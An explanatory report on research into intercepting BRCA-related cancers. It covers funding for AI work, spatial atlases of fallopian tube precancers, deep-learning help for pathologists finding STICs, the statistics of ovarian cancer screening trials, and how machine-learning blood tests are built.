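The foundation's priorities moved towards interception over the same period. Its 2019 grants were for early detection, diagnosis and therapy. By 2023 its priorities were early detection, prevention and interception. For 2026 it would not consider proposals that dealt only with treatments or with late-stage cancer, according to *Two BRCA-related opportunities from Gray Foundation*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco to its researchers.

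The same notice describes two programmes for 2026. Team Science offered up to $1 million a year for three years. The other programme was new and funded research using data from the foundation's atlas of precancers. Gray Foundation's *Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas Discovery Program* (2025), the call for proposals issued on November 6, limited these grants to $250,000 a year for up to two years. AI is the first topic on UCSF's list of the foundation's interests for this second programme.

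An atlas grant can pay up to $500,000, and a Team Science grant up to $3 million. This difference explains an apparent contradiction in the size of the 2026 awards. Hadley counts Elham Azizi, whose grant is worth up to $500,000, among 16 recipients, but 16 grants of that size would total only $8 million.

If all 16 awards came out of the $35 million and stayed within those limits, at most five could be atlas grants, worth no more than $2.5 million together. The atlas grants may also have been in addition to the $35 million. The University of Pittsburgh and the UCSF Department of Surgery's *Congratulations to Dr. Valerie M. Weaver* (2026) both describe the 16 teams as part of Team Science and do not mention a second programme. The foundation does not seem to have published a breakdown that would settle this.

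The larger Team Science grants also fund work that uses AI, such as Freiman's project, but they don't require it. At Pittsburgh, T. Rinda Soong and Shikhar Uttam's project will mainly produce a 3D atlas of the lesions that lead to ovarian cancer. They will use computational methods to build it, but their university doesn't specify whether these include machine learning.

### Is AI close to the centre?

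The table sorts the projects by how much they appear to depend on machine learning. "Absent" means the published description does not mention it. Judgements based only on a title or a researcher's name are tentative.

| Project | Paid for by | Published amount | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune-Interception Initiative (Hunter) | The institute | $5 million over five years | Absent |
| Bowman's project | The institute | None | Possibly incidental |
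| Chodosh's project | The institute | None | Unclear |
| Katona and Shaffer's project | The institute | None | Unclear |
| Non-coding changes in BRCA genes (Barash) | Basser Center | None | Central |
| Assessment of STICs (Simons) | Basser Center | None | Central |
| Carbon-13 imaging (Edmonds) | Basser Center | None | Absent |
| MRI of the fallopian tubes (Freiman) | Gray Foundation | None | Central |
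| Models of precancer (Azizi) | Gray Foundation | Up to $500,000 over two years | Central |
| 3D atlas of ovarian precancers (Soong and Uttam) | Gray Foundation | None | Possibly incidental |

Of the institute's four projects, Bowman's is the most likely to involve machine learning, because scientists who study how proteins move rely heavily on computers. Even in that project, AI would be only one of several tools for understanding and treating cancer.

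The Next Web wrote that AI "sits close to the centre" of how the institute "intends to work". There is a reasonable case for this, since the claim is about intentions and Penn included AI in its plans for early detection, which is half of interception. If machine learning proves to be the best way to find abnormal cells, it could become central to the institute's work even if it takes up little of the budget. There is no public account of how most of the gift is being used, so some of it could already be paying for AI detection work.

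The projects Penn has named so far suggest that AI is not a major part of what the institute funds. The only one with a published budget is for vaccines, and Penn Medicine's 2026 article about the institute's progress doesn't mention AI. The table lists a funder other than the institute for every project that clearly depends on machine learning.

The confirmed share of the gift going to AI is therefore zero, and nobody outside Penn can calculate the real share. Even if Bowman's, Chodosh's, and Katona and Shaffer's projects were entirely about AI, and each received the most the Basser Center normally pays, they would account for only about 2% of the $55 million. For The Next Web's headline to be right about the money, AI would have to take up most of the $49 million that Penn has not publicly explained.

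## The tissue bank and the atlas of precancers

Scientists have to study precancerous cells to find out what they release, which a blood test could detect, and what they need, which a drug could target. *Spatial proteomics of ovarian cancer precursors* (2025) measured more than 10,000 proteins in STICs and in the ovarian cancers growing alongside them. The two had very similar proteins, so some drugs that work on the cancer might also work on a STIC. The researchers also blocked an enzyme that cells use to make cholesterol. This harmed ovarian cancer cells in the laboratory and made carboplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug, more effective, but STICs might respond differently.

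### Why the tissue is scarce

Much of the tissue comes from carriers who have had preventive surgery, and most of it contains no lesion. *Assessing the impact of deep-learning assistance on the histopathological diagnosis* (Bogaerts, Steenbeek et al., 2024) reports that pathologists find a STIC without cancer in up to 3% of these operations on high-risk women, compared with about 0.1% in women at ordinary risk. Surgeons would therefore have to operate on at least 1,000 high-risk women to collect 30 such STICs.

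Pathologists also miss some STICs. The recommended method for examining carriers' tubes concentrates on the fringed end, where most STICs occur, but still leaves 2–3 mm between cuts. *Additional sectioning and AI-assisted diagnosis reveal underdiagnosis of serous (pre)malignancies* (Bouwmeester, Gootzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median STIC is only 1.5 mm across. A whole lesion can therefore lie between two cuts. When a pathologist does find one, diagnosing it uses up some of the tissue, and a small lesion can run out after a few slices.

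Tissue from advanced cancer is much easier to get than tissue from precancers. *Single cell spatial atlas of high grade serous ovarian cancer* (2026) covers 280 patients whose cancer had spread. The largest comparable study of ovarian precancers included only nine women who had a STIC but no cancer.

Breast researchers have the same problem. Joan Brugge, a cell biologist at Harvard Medical School, found changes in breast tissue that accumulate with age and with BRCA mutations. But she had too few samples to tell which of these changes help start cancer, according to Harvard Medical School's *Pushing to prevent BRCA-related cancers*. Precancers of the pancreas are probably even harder to get from carriers, because surgeons do not remove a healthy pancreas as a precaution.

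### The biobank and the atlas

The Basser Biobank stores samples, and the Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas stores data. Penn Medicine said in 2022 that the institute would use both.

Penn does not appear to have published how many samples the biobank holds, who manages it or whether scientists elsewhere can use them. More information is available about two related collections. Penn Medicine's *UPCC 27112 Cancer Risk Evaluation Program BioBank* describes an invitation-only study of 1,000 people at high risk of breast, ovarian, pancreatic and other cancers. The researchers are studying whether blood markers are associated with later cancer or with the long-term effects of preventive surgery. Penn also has a registry of families with a known or suspected inherited risk, one of the largest in the world according to FORCE's *Identification and Analysis of Families With Genetic Susceptibility To Cancer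 Registry*. Either collection could overlap with the Basser Biobank, but neither description mentions it by name.

The atlas is better documented. Peter Sorger and Sandro Santagata of Harvard Medical School develop and maintain its online portal with a grant from the Gray Foundation. The portal runs on Synapse, a data-sharing platform. Sage Bionetworks' *Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas* lists breast, ovarian, pancreatic and prostate cancer among its subjects. Harvard Medical School describes the atlas more narrowly, as a resource on early breast and ovarian cancers, which may account for most of the data so far. The data include measurements of individual cells and their positions in the tissue, as well as more traditional genetic studies. Sorger says the repositories that the US National Institutes of Health supports have no organised place for much of this material.

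At least part of it is public. The fallopian tube data described below are free to explore on cBioPortal, a website for cancer data, and the raw gene-activity files are in a public archive.

Samples from several hospitals can be compared only if every hospital handles them the same way. For the breast part of the atlas, Brugge's group worked with teams at Penn, Massachusetts General Hospital and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to standardise how they collect, process and transport tissue, according to Harvard Medical School's *A major new database for breast cancer research*.

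### From a slice of tissue to a map of cells

The ovarian study, *Multimodal Spatial Profiling Reveals Immune Suppression and Microenvironment Remodeling in Fallopian Tube Precursors* (Kader, Lin and colleagues, 2025), began with 44 fallopian tube samples preserved in wax. Sorger and Santagata supervised it with Ronny Drapkin of the Basser Center, and the Gray Foundation helped fund it.

The team cut slices 5 micrometres thick, which is thinner than most cells. They stained one slice from each sample with the pink and purple dyes that pathologists ordinarily use to identify lesions. They treated another with antibodies that each attach to one protein and carry a fluorescent dye. They added a few antibodies, photographed the slice under a microscope, bleached the dyes and started again with different antibodies. After 13 rounds they had pictures of about 30 proteins in the same cells.

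Software then joined the pictures and lined up the rounds. Next, a program called UnMICST outlined each cell. This is the first step that uses machine learning, since UnMICST is a neural network trained on images in which people had marked the nuclei by hand. The result is a large table with a row for each cell and a column for the brightness of each protein.

The next step is to identify each cell's type. Some laboratories train a classifier to do this, but Kader and colleagues used simpler rules. They set a brightness cut-off for each protein, checked it by eye and used earlier research to decide which combination of proteins identifies each type. For example, they classified a cell with CD8, CD103 and CD45RO as a tissue-resident memory T cell, an immune cell that stays in one part of the body.

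To find out which cells lie together, the team used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method better known for sorting documents by topic. A small area of tissue takes the place of a document, and the features of its cells take the place of words. The method treats each area as a blend of patterns that recur across the tissue:

P(w | d) = Σₖ P(w | k) × P(k | d)

Here w is a cell feature, d is an area and k is a pattern. P(w | k) is how common the feature is in the pattern, and P(k | d) is how much of the area the pattern accounts for. This is also machine learning, but it needs no labelled examples. Scientists choose the number of patterns, and the program finds them. Kader and colleagues found 21 patterns among 42 million cells. In one pattern, most cells were macrophages, immune cells that can either attack a tumour or protect it.

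To see which genes were active, they also measured RNA in another slice from each of the 35 samples with enough tissue left, which gave 542 usable regions. Each region contained many cells, so the measurements are averages. Single-cell sequencing gives finer detail because it reads the RNA of one cell at a time, but scientists have to separate the tissue first, so they lose track of where each cell was.

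Errors early in this process affect every later step. If the software's outline of an abnormal cell includes part of a neighbouring T cell, the table will contain a cell that seems to be both. Tissue can also come off the glass during repeated staining, and the team had to discard the rounds in which that happened. Brightness varies with how a laboratory prepares and stains its samples, so a cut-off or trained classifier that works in one laboratory can fail in another.

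The small number of patients is harder to fix. Cells from one woman tend to resemble each other, so for questions about how women differ, 42 million cells from 43 women are closer to 43 examples than to 42 million. The team's statistical models account for this similarity, but they cannot supply the information that more patients would.

### Immune cells around the first lesions

Of the 43 women, 19 had precancers but no cancer, and 24 had a STIC alongside invasive cancer. Just over half had inherited a BRCA mutation.

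| Lesion | Women | Carriers | Cells with signs of an interferon response | Cells with HLA-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p53 signature, no cancer | 10 | 10 | 22% | 4% |
| STIC, no cancer | 9 | 5 | 33% | 16% |
| STIC alongside cancer | 24 | 7 | 43% | 26% |
| The cancer itself | same 24 | same 7 | 26% | 18% |

Interferons are alarm signals that cells usually produce in response to a virus. In these lesions, the trigger may be the cell's own DNA. When chromosomes separate badly, pieces can end up in a small extra nucleus, which may burst and spill DNA into the rest of the cell. Kader and colleagues saw such burst nuclei even in STICs from women without cancer, earlier than they had expected.

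The immune system seems to respond early too. One type of dendritic cell shows fragments of abnormal cells to T cells. Activated cells of this type were about 10 times as common in p53 signatures as in the normal lining of the tube, and 15 times as common in STICs without cancer. CD8 T cells, which can kill abnormal cells, were twice as common within these STICs as in normal lining and 10 times as common in the tissue around them.

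In the tissue around STICs found alongside cancer, the activated dendritic cells were about 12 times scarcer than around STICs without cancer. There were fewer CD8 T cells, and more of those within the lesion showed signs of exhaustion, a state in which they work poorly. Macrophages were more common. Natural killer cells, another type that attacks abnormal cells, were rare even in normal tissue and almost absent here. The abnormal cells may be partly responsible, because they have a surface protein, HLA-E, that can inhibit natural killer cells.

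If this is how the disease develops, a treatment that strengthens the immune response would probably have a better chance against an early STIC than a late one. *Transcriptomic analysis of tissue-resident memory T cells of the fallopian tube* (2026) offers some support. It found that T cells from patients' healthy-looking fallopian tubes reacted in the laboratory to the same patients' tumours, which had already spread. About 18% of the T cell families overlapped with those in the tumours. These results don't show that the T cells were there before the cancer.

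The main weakness of the study by Kader and colleagues is that it compares different women, each at a single point in time. The women with cancer had a median age of 65.5, compared with 47 for the others, and far fewer of them were carriers. Adding age to the main model of immune cells did not improve it, which is reassuring, but a study this small cannot fully separate the effects of age, mutation and disease. Some of the later STICs may also not be precancers, since earlier research suggests that about a quarter of STICs found alongside cancer are cancer cells that have spread back to the tube.

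### AI that looks for STICs on slides

A more direct use of AI is to help pathologists find these lesions on ordinary slides. A group led from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands trained a neural network on 118 cases with a STIC or a similar but milder lesion, and 51 without. The network achieved an area under the curve of 0.98 on a test set of 327 slides and 0.95 on another of 186. The area under the curve is the chance that the network scores a random slide with a lesion higher than a random slide without one.

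Bogaerts and colleagues then tested whether the model helps people. They asked 26 pathologists and trainees from 11 countries to examine 100 slides, 30 of which had a lesion. Each person saw every slide twice, once with the model's suggestions and once without, at least four weeks apart. The model drew a box around anything that looked abnormal.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of slides with a lesion that readers flagged) | 82% | 93% |
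| Specificity (share of slides without a lesion that readers cleared) | 92% | 97% |
| Median time per slide | 156 seconds | 114 seconds |
| Agreement between readers (kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Sensitivity improved for 22 of the 26 readers and stayed the same for the other four. Sensitivity and specificity do not usually improve together, because a tool that finds more lesions usually raises more false alarms.

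Lesions were much more common in this test than in a hospital. Suppose instead that 30 of 1,000 slides had one. At the rates above, readers without AI would flag about 25 of the 30, along with 78 healthy slides. With AI they would flag 28, along with 29 healthy slides. That is a large improvement, although about half the flagged slides would still be healthy. Pathologists could identify many of these healthy slides with extra stains, which the readers in the study requested for most of the slides they suspected.

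*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Supporting Histopathologic and Molecular Characterization of Gynecological Cancers* (2025) is less favourable to the model, citing an F1 score of only 0.35. This score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real lesions it finds, and 1 is perfect. The review attributes the low score partly to the small size of the lesions, some of which have fewer than 30 cells. The gap between 0.35 and 0.98 probably arises because it is easier to tell that a slide contains something abnormal than to say exactly what or where it is. Similarly, the experts who labelled the slides agreed well on whether tissue was abnormal (a kappa of 0.86) but much less on which lesion it was (0.53).

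The model also did worse than expected in a later study. Bouwmeester and colleagues cut 1,437 new slices, 0.15 mm apart, from the tissue of 19 carriers who had had preventive surgery. The first examination had found no STIC or cancer in the tubes of five of the women, but they later developed cancer in the lining of the abdomen. The new slices showed a STIC or a cancer in all five. The researchers found nothing in five other women who also had no STIC at the first examination and stayed free of cancer for ten years.

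A woman's risk of this later cancer is about 0.9% if pathologists find no STIC at surgery, and up to 27.5% if they find one. Some women in the study developed cancer after a STIC that showed no invasion of the tissue beneath it, even in the deeper slices. Cells from a STIC may therefore spread before there is anything a pathologist would call cancer, which would leave less time for interception.

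In the new slices, 84 slides had a STIC or a milder lesion. The model and the human reviewers both found 53, the model alone found 5, and the reviewers alone found 26, so the model missed almost a third. This is not a reliable estimate of its sensitivity, because many of the slides showed the same lesion at different depths and the main reviewer knew which women had developed cancer. But Bouwmeester and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the misses is that the model did not generalise well to new material. The model did find one STIC that pathologists had missed on the original slides.

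They doubt that cutting so many extra slices for every carrier would be worth the cost, since most carriers have no lesions to find. AI could make it worthwhile if it makes healthy slides much quicker to check, but it would first have to miss fewer lesions.

The Dutch Cancer Society paid for both studies. Michiel Simons, a senior member of the team, also had the Basser Center grant for adding deep learning to the assessment of STICs, but neither paper lists that grant among its funding.

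### Modelling how a lesion develops

Elham Azizi will work with José McFaline-Figueroa's laboratory at Columbia to study breast and gynaecological cancers linked to BRCA mutations. In the two-year plan Hadley describes, the team will first combine single-cell, spatial and imaging data from the atlas and train models to describe the early changes in a form people can interpret. The team will then try to work out which genes control which others, where the different cells lie and how early states develop into cancer.

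That last step is difficult because nobody can follow a single lesion over time, so the models must arrange samples from different women into a sequence. Kader and colleagues did this by assuming an order, from normal tissue through p53 signatures and STICs to cancer, and requiring gene activity to change in one direction along it. An AI model could drop that requirement and allow for several routes, and for lesions that never progress. But a more flexible model needs more data, and it might misclassify a difference between two women, or two hospitals, as a stage of the disease.

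Azizi wants the models to be "mechanism-aware", meaning they should detect patterns and also help explain how cells affect each other. She might infer from such a model that a signal from abnormal cells drives away dendritic cells. Other scientists could then block that signal in laboratory-grown tissue or mice to see whether the dendritic cells stay. The award is from the summer of 2026, so it is too early to expect results.

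## What a test for healthy carriers must achieve

A blood test that found ovarian cancer early could let carriers delay surgery more safely. But even with a very accurate test, most positive results can be false. Testing can also find cancers earlier without saving lives, as happened in the largest trial of ovarian cancer screening.

### What a positive result means

A test's sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears) do not tell a woman with a positive result how likely she is to have cancer. For that she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It also depends on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested:

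PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line counts the correct alarms and the bottom line counts all of them.

Suppose doctors give an imaginary blood test with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity to 10,000 women in each of three groups. For simplicity, the table counts every woman who develops ovarian cancer within a year as having it on the day of the test.

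| Group | Women who develop cancer in a year | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 carriers from age 35 | 100 | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| BRCA2 carriers from age 45 | 50 | 30 | about 100 | 23% |
| Women in general, after menopause | 6.5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

The carriers' yearly risks of 1% and 0.5% are assumptions from *Specialist oncological surgery for removal of the ovaries and fallopian tubes*. The general figure of 65.4 cases per 100,000 women a year comes from the unscreened group in a British trial that Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) report in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*.

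The number of false alarms is almost the same in every group, but BRCA1 carriers have about 15 times as many cancers to find. For them, raising the test's sensitivity to 90% would increase the PPV from 38% to 48%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would increase it to 86%.

A carrier's risk peaks between ages 61 and 70, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A positive result at 35 is therefore less likely to be correct than one at 65, and the younger woman has more to lose from an unnecessary operation.

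A negative result would be only partly reassuring. The imaginary test would miss 40 of the 100 cancers in BRCA1 carriers, so a carrier who tested negative would still have a 0.4% chance of developing ovarian cancer that year. That is about six times the risk of the average woman in the British trial.

False alarms also add up over time. If errors were independent, ten yearly tests with 99% specificity would give about 10% of healthy women at least one false alarm. Testing three times a year for ten years would raise that to 26%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a woman with a harmless cyst may test positive repeatedly. Fewer women would then have false alarms, but some of them would have several.

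### Lesions that would never have mattered

Precancers would be more common than cancers among the women tested. If 3% of them had a STIC, about the highest rate that pathologists find in preventive surgery, the same hypothetical test would have a PPV of 65%. This would be the chance that a woman who tested positive had a STIC, not the chance that she would develop cancer.

Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have caused harm. It differs from a false alarm because the test result is correct. PanINs rarely become cancer, but they are so common that a perfect test for them would flag most of the people who took it. Suppose 10,000 BRCA2 carriers took the test and all had at least one PanIN. With a lifetime pancreatic cancer risk of 5–10%, 500 to 1,000 would develop the disease. The other 9,000 to 9,500 would have learned about a lesion that was never going to harm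 them, and might have been treated for it.

Overdiagnosis also makes screening look more successful than it is, since people with harmless lesions survive with or without treatment. Menon and colleagues describe four early trials of lung cancer screening in which the screened groups had a larger share of early-stage cancers. Screening increased the total number of cancers found but did not reduce the number of late-stage cancers or the death rate.

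Lead-time bias has a similar effect. Suppose a woman is diagnosed with ovarian cancer at 60, after developing symptoms, and dies at 63. If a test had found the cancer at 57 and she had still died at 63, she would have survived six years after diagnosis instead of three. She would count as a five-year survivor without having lived any longer.

Researchers can avoid both problems by assigning people at random to screening or no screening and comparing how many in each whole group die of the disease.

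### A trial of 200,000 women

Between 2001 and 2005, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) recruited 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50–74 with no strong family history of ovarian cancer. A quarter had a yearly blood test, a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan and half had no screening. Screening ended in 2011, after a median of eight rounds, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020.

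The blood test measured CA-125, a protein that often rises in women with ovarian cancer. Doctors have traditionally treated a level above 35 units per millilitre as suspicious. UKCTOCS instead used the Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm (ROCA), a statistical method for detecting a rise above each woman's own usual level. Women with a worrying result had another blood test and, if their risk was high enough, an ultrasound.

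This worked well by the usual measures. *Screening and prevention of ovarian cancer* gives a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 99.8% for the main type of ovarian cancer, both higher than those of the imaginary test above. The blood test also found more cancers at stage I, when they are still confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes.

| Per 10,000 women | Blood test | Ultrasound | No screening |
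|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I cancers | 31 | 24 | 21 |
| Stage II cancers | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Stage III cancers | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Stage IV cancers | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Deaths from the disease | 58 | 57 | 61 |

The small differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. Compared with no screening, the death rate was 4% lower in the blood test group, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 10% higher. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, but it found no clear sign of one after a median follow-up of 16 years.

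Overdiagnosis does not seem to be the main explanation, because all three groups had a similar total number of cancers. Menon and colleagues think the cancers the blood test caught earlier were probably aggressive ones that early treatment could not cure. In the blood test group, 15% of women with stage I cancer died of it, compared with 9% in the unscreened group.

Screening also barely reduced the number of stage III cancers, which are the most common and usually fatal. Stage III and IV cancers together fell by only about 10%. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast cancer screening trials that found no reduction in deaths in trials where late-stage cancers fell by less than 10%, and an average reduction of 28% where they fell by at least 20%.

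UKCTOCS shows that finding more cancers at stage I is not enough to prove that a test saves lives. In a large American trial, screening with yearly ultrasound and a fixed CA-125 cut-off did not reduce deaths either. Treatment has improved since 2011, so earlier detection might help more now.

### Testing women at high risk more often

UKCTOCS left out women at high inherited risk, so its result may not apply to carriers. BRCA-related ovarian cancers respond better to treatment, and three other studies tested high-risk women every three or four months instead of once a year.

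| Study | Women | Cancers found by testing | Hidden cancers found at preventive surgery | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK FOCSS, phase II | 4,348 at high risk, 21% known carriers | 13 | 6 | 10.8% |
| Two US trials, combined | 3,692 at raised risk, about 20% carriers | 9 | 9 | 4.6% |
| ALDO (UK) | 767 carriers | 6 | 2 | 75% |

Rosenthal, Fraser and colleagues (2017) report the first study in *Evidence of Stage Shift in Women Diagnosed With Ovarian Cancer*. No woman developed symptoms of ovarian cancer between tests. Of the 19 women diagnosed within a year of a test, 37% had advanced disease (stage IIIb or IV), compared with 94% of the 18 diagnosed later, after their screening had ended. The women diagnosed during screening were also less likely to need chemotherapy before surgery.

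The study's sensitivity of 94.7% is partly an estimate. Testing found 13 cancers, and surgeons removed six more from women who had chosen preventive surgery after a normal result. Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that testing would eventually have found five of those six, which gives 18 out of 19. If all six count as missed, the sensitivity is 68%. The positive predictive value also includes those five cancers. Without them it falls to 8%, because 13 of the 162 women who had surgery after a worrying result had cancer.

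*Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer using the Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm*, by Skates, Greene and colleagues including Susan Domchek of the Basser Center, combined the American trials. Three of the six cancers that arose during screening were early-stage, compared with about 10% in older studies of BRCA1 carriers. One woman's CA-125 began to climb three and a half years into the study, and the rise led doctors to a stage II cancer while her level was still below the usual cut-off of 35. Under that cut-off, she would not have had an ultrasound until after year six.

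With so few cancers, one or two more late cases would have changed the result considerably. Surgeons in the British and American studies also found a combined 15 cancers in women with normal test results. Eleven of these were early-stage, compared with eight of the 22 cancers that testing found. Skates and colleagues point out that testing might still have caught these 15 cancers early if surgeons had not removed them first. Even so, a normal CA-125 result does not rule out a small cancer, and the goal of interception is to find something even smaller.

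*The avoiding late diagnosis of ovarian cancer (ALDO) project* (2022) describes a trial run of the same approach in ordinary British care. Its PPV of 75% is much higher, probably in part because all the women were carriers and no longer had routine yearly scans, which often show harmless cysts. But there were only eight cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%.

ALDO's researchers also calculated that testing would save the National Health Service about £18,000 per woman over a lifetime and add an average of 0.046 years of life, or 17 days (Philpott 2022, supplement). Their model uses survival figures from another study and assumes that women whose cancers are found early live longer. It therefore cannot show that screening lengthens lives, and UKCTOCS is a good reason not to assume it does.

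None of the three studies could show whether testing saves lives, because none had a randomly chosen group that went unscreened. Researchers thought high-risk women and their doctors would not accept such a group. Rosenthal and colleagues could not even compare survival, because only three of their 37 patients with cancer had died.

The evidence for surgery is stronger. *Screening, Risk Reduction Strategies, and Clinical Management of Unaffected Carriers* cites a Polish study of 1,814 women with BRCA1 mutations who had ultrasound screening. Two of the 659 who later had their ovaries removed died of ovarian or tubal cancer, compared with 27 of the other 1,155. The women chose whether to have surgery, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference in deaths is large.

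England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, allows CA-125 testing every four months for BRCA1 carriers over 35 and BRCA2 carriers over 40 who delay or decline surgery. Doctors must explain that testing does not lower the risk of cancer and is not an alternative to surgery.

### Why carriers are the best people to test

A new test is still most likely to be useful in carriers. In the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, the PPV was 42.9% in known carriers and 7.7% in women whose mutation status was unknown. Hidden cancers are also fairly common in carriers who delay risk-reducing surgery. The ASCO Post's *Prevalence of High-Grade Serous Carcinoma at Risk-Reducing Salpingo-Oophorectomy* reports that surgeons found hidden cancers in 1.5% of 1,667 carriers without symptoms who had the operation after the recommended age.

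A false alarm can also do less harm to a carrier who has finished having children, because it leads to an operation that her doctors already recommend. Skates and colleagues therefore think that about 20 operations for each cancer found may be acceptable in this group. That rate would be much harder to justify for a woman of 30 who wants children, or for someone at ordinary risk. *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer* reports that in the large American trial of women at average risk, about 15% of those who had surgery after a false alarm had complications.

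### When there is nothing to see on a scan

Doctors usually want a scan to confirm a worrying blood test before they operate. In the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, testing after the first round found cancer in 12 women, five of whom had a normal ultrasound at the time. The median wait between the worrying test and the diagnosis was 82 days, partly because normal scans gave false reassurance and some women were reluctant to have surgery.

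Better blood tests would make this more common. Menon and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that most aggressive stage I ovarian cancers are only 0.4–1.3 cm across, and a typical STIC is much smaller. *Screening and prevention of ovarian cancer* argues that doctors must be willing to operate because of a rising marker alone. ALDO took a step towards this by referring women straight to a gynaecologist when their estimated risk of having cancer reached 1 in 33, without waiting for a scan or another blood test.

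A positive test for a precancer of the pancreas would be harder to act on. A surgeon cannot remove a PanIN that no scan can locate, and taking out the whole pancreas would be too drastic. Doctors could scan the patient more often, but anything a scan picked up might already be a tumour.

With a drug, a surgeon would not have to find the lesion first. But Penn Medicine's *New strategy intercepts pancreatic cancer by eliminating microscopic lesions* (2026) warns that researchers must think carefully about whom to treat, since the patients would not have cancer. Doctors might also have to use the same blood test that prompted the treatment to judge whether the drug had worked.

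## Blood tests read by machine learning

CA-125 is a single protein, and a small ovarian cancer may not release enough of it to stand out. Newer tests check one blood sample for many signs of cancer and often use machine learning to combine them. The largest trial of such a test enrolled 142,250 people in England, and its main results came out in September 2026. The test found hundreds of cancers, but the people who took it were as likely to have a late-stage diagnosis as those who did not.

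### What a small lesion leaves in the blood

Dying cells release fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Most of it comes from healthy blood cells, but a little may come from a tumour or a precancer. A fragment from abnormal cells can carry one of their mutations, such as the TP53 mutation in a STIC or the KRAS mutation in a PanIN. It can also have unusual methylation, a pattern of chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. Each organ has its own pattern, so methylation can suggest where a fragment came from.

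Fragment length is another clue. In a living cell, DNA winds around small spools of protein. When the cell dies, enzymes cut mostly between the spools and leave pieces about 170 letters long. People with cancer often have more short pieces than usual, although not all of these come from the tumour.

Cells also release proteins and vesicles, which are tiny membrane-wrapped packages that carry proteins and genetic material. *Proteomic Profiling of Extracellular Vesicle-Enriched Plasma Using Mag-Net for Biomarker Discovery* compared vesicle-rich blood samples from people with pancreatic cancer, people with harmless bile duct disease and healthy people. Some of the protein changes appeared in both diseases.

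A rough calculation shows how little DNA a small lesion might leave. A 10 ml tube of blood yields about 4 ml of plasma, the liquid part. Suppose each millilitre of plasma holds 5 nanograms (5,000 picograms) of cell-free DNA. One copy of the human genome weighs about 3.3 picograms, so the tube holds:

(4 × 5,000) / 3.3 ≈ 6,000 copies

Nearly all of these come from healthy cells. The table compares a tumour 1 cm across with a STIC 1.5 mm across, the median size that Bouwmeester and colleagues reported. It assumes that the tumour supplies 1 in 10,000 of the copies and that both lesions release the same amount of DNA per cell.

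| | Tumour, 1 cm | STIC, 1.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 300 million | 100,000 |
| Share of the cell-free DNA | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| Copies of one mutation in the tube | 0.6 | 0.0002 |
| Abnormal fragments if the test looks in 1,000 places | 600 | 0.2 |

With an average of 0.6 copies per tube, about 55% of tubes from people with the tumour would contain no copy of the mutation, so no algorithm could detect it in them. For the STIC, only about one tube in 5,000 would contain a copy.

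Looking in 1,000 places at once gives a test far more chances to detect a cancer. But the laboratory must then read 6 million fragments, and misreading just one in 100,000 would produce 60 false signals. Those would hide the STIC's fragments but not the tumour's 600. The true figures vary widely between people, and a STIC might release even fewer fragments than this because it has not invaded the tissue beneath it, where the blood vessels are.

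Proteins may be easier to detect, since one cell can release many copies of the same protein. But healthy cells usually make that protein too, so a test has to detect a small rise above a level that varies from person to person. A test could also look for the body's reaction to a lesion. Kader and colleagues found immune cells gathering around STICs even in women without cancer, but many other conditions also provoke the immune system.

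### How researchers build a test

Researchers begin with blood from people with cancer (cases) and people without it (controls). GRAIL, the American company behind the Galleri test, did this with about 15,000 people in the United States and Canada, according to *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*. The easiest cases to recruit are patients already diagnosed, and the easiest controls are healthy volunteers. Both choices make a test look better than it is, because a screening test has to find cancers before they cause symptoms and tell them apart from the cysts, infections and inflamed organs that other people of the same age have.

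The laboratory then measures the DNA or proteins. If it handles the two groups' samples differently, the program may learn to recognise the handling. *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* found that very long fragments mostly form after the blood has left the body. Suppose a cancer clinic processes its tubes within an hour, while the volunteers' tubes sit on a bench until evening. A program could separate the two groups by their long fragments, then fail at any hospital that treats all its tubes alike. Researchers can reduce this problem, called a batch effect, by collecting cases and controls in the same places and mixing them in every laboratory run.

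Millions of fragments are too many to compare one by one, so researchers summarise them as a smaller set of numbers called features. *Clinical Validation of a Cell-Free DNA Fragmentome Assay* describes a lung cancer test that divides most of the genome into 504 regions and calculates the ratio of short to long fragments in each. Each region contributes about 80,000 fragments, enough for a fairly stable ratio. The ratios followed a similar pattern along the genome in 395 people without cancer but varied widely in 181 people with lung cancer.

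In training, the program learns how much weight to give each feature. One of the simplest models adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

P(cancer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b sets the starting level. The program adjusts b and the weights until the probabilities are high for cases and low for controls. With few people and many features, it can succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher studies five cases and five controls and takes 10,000 measurements of each person, none of them related to cancer. About 80 of the measurements will still separate the two groups perfectly.

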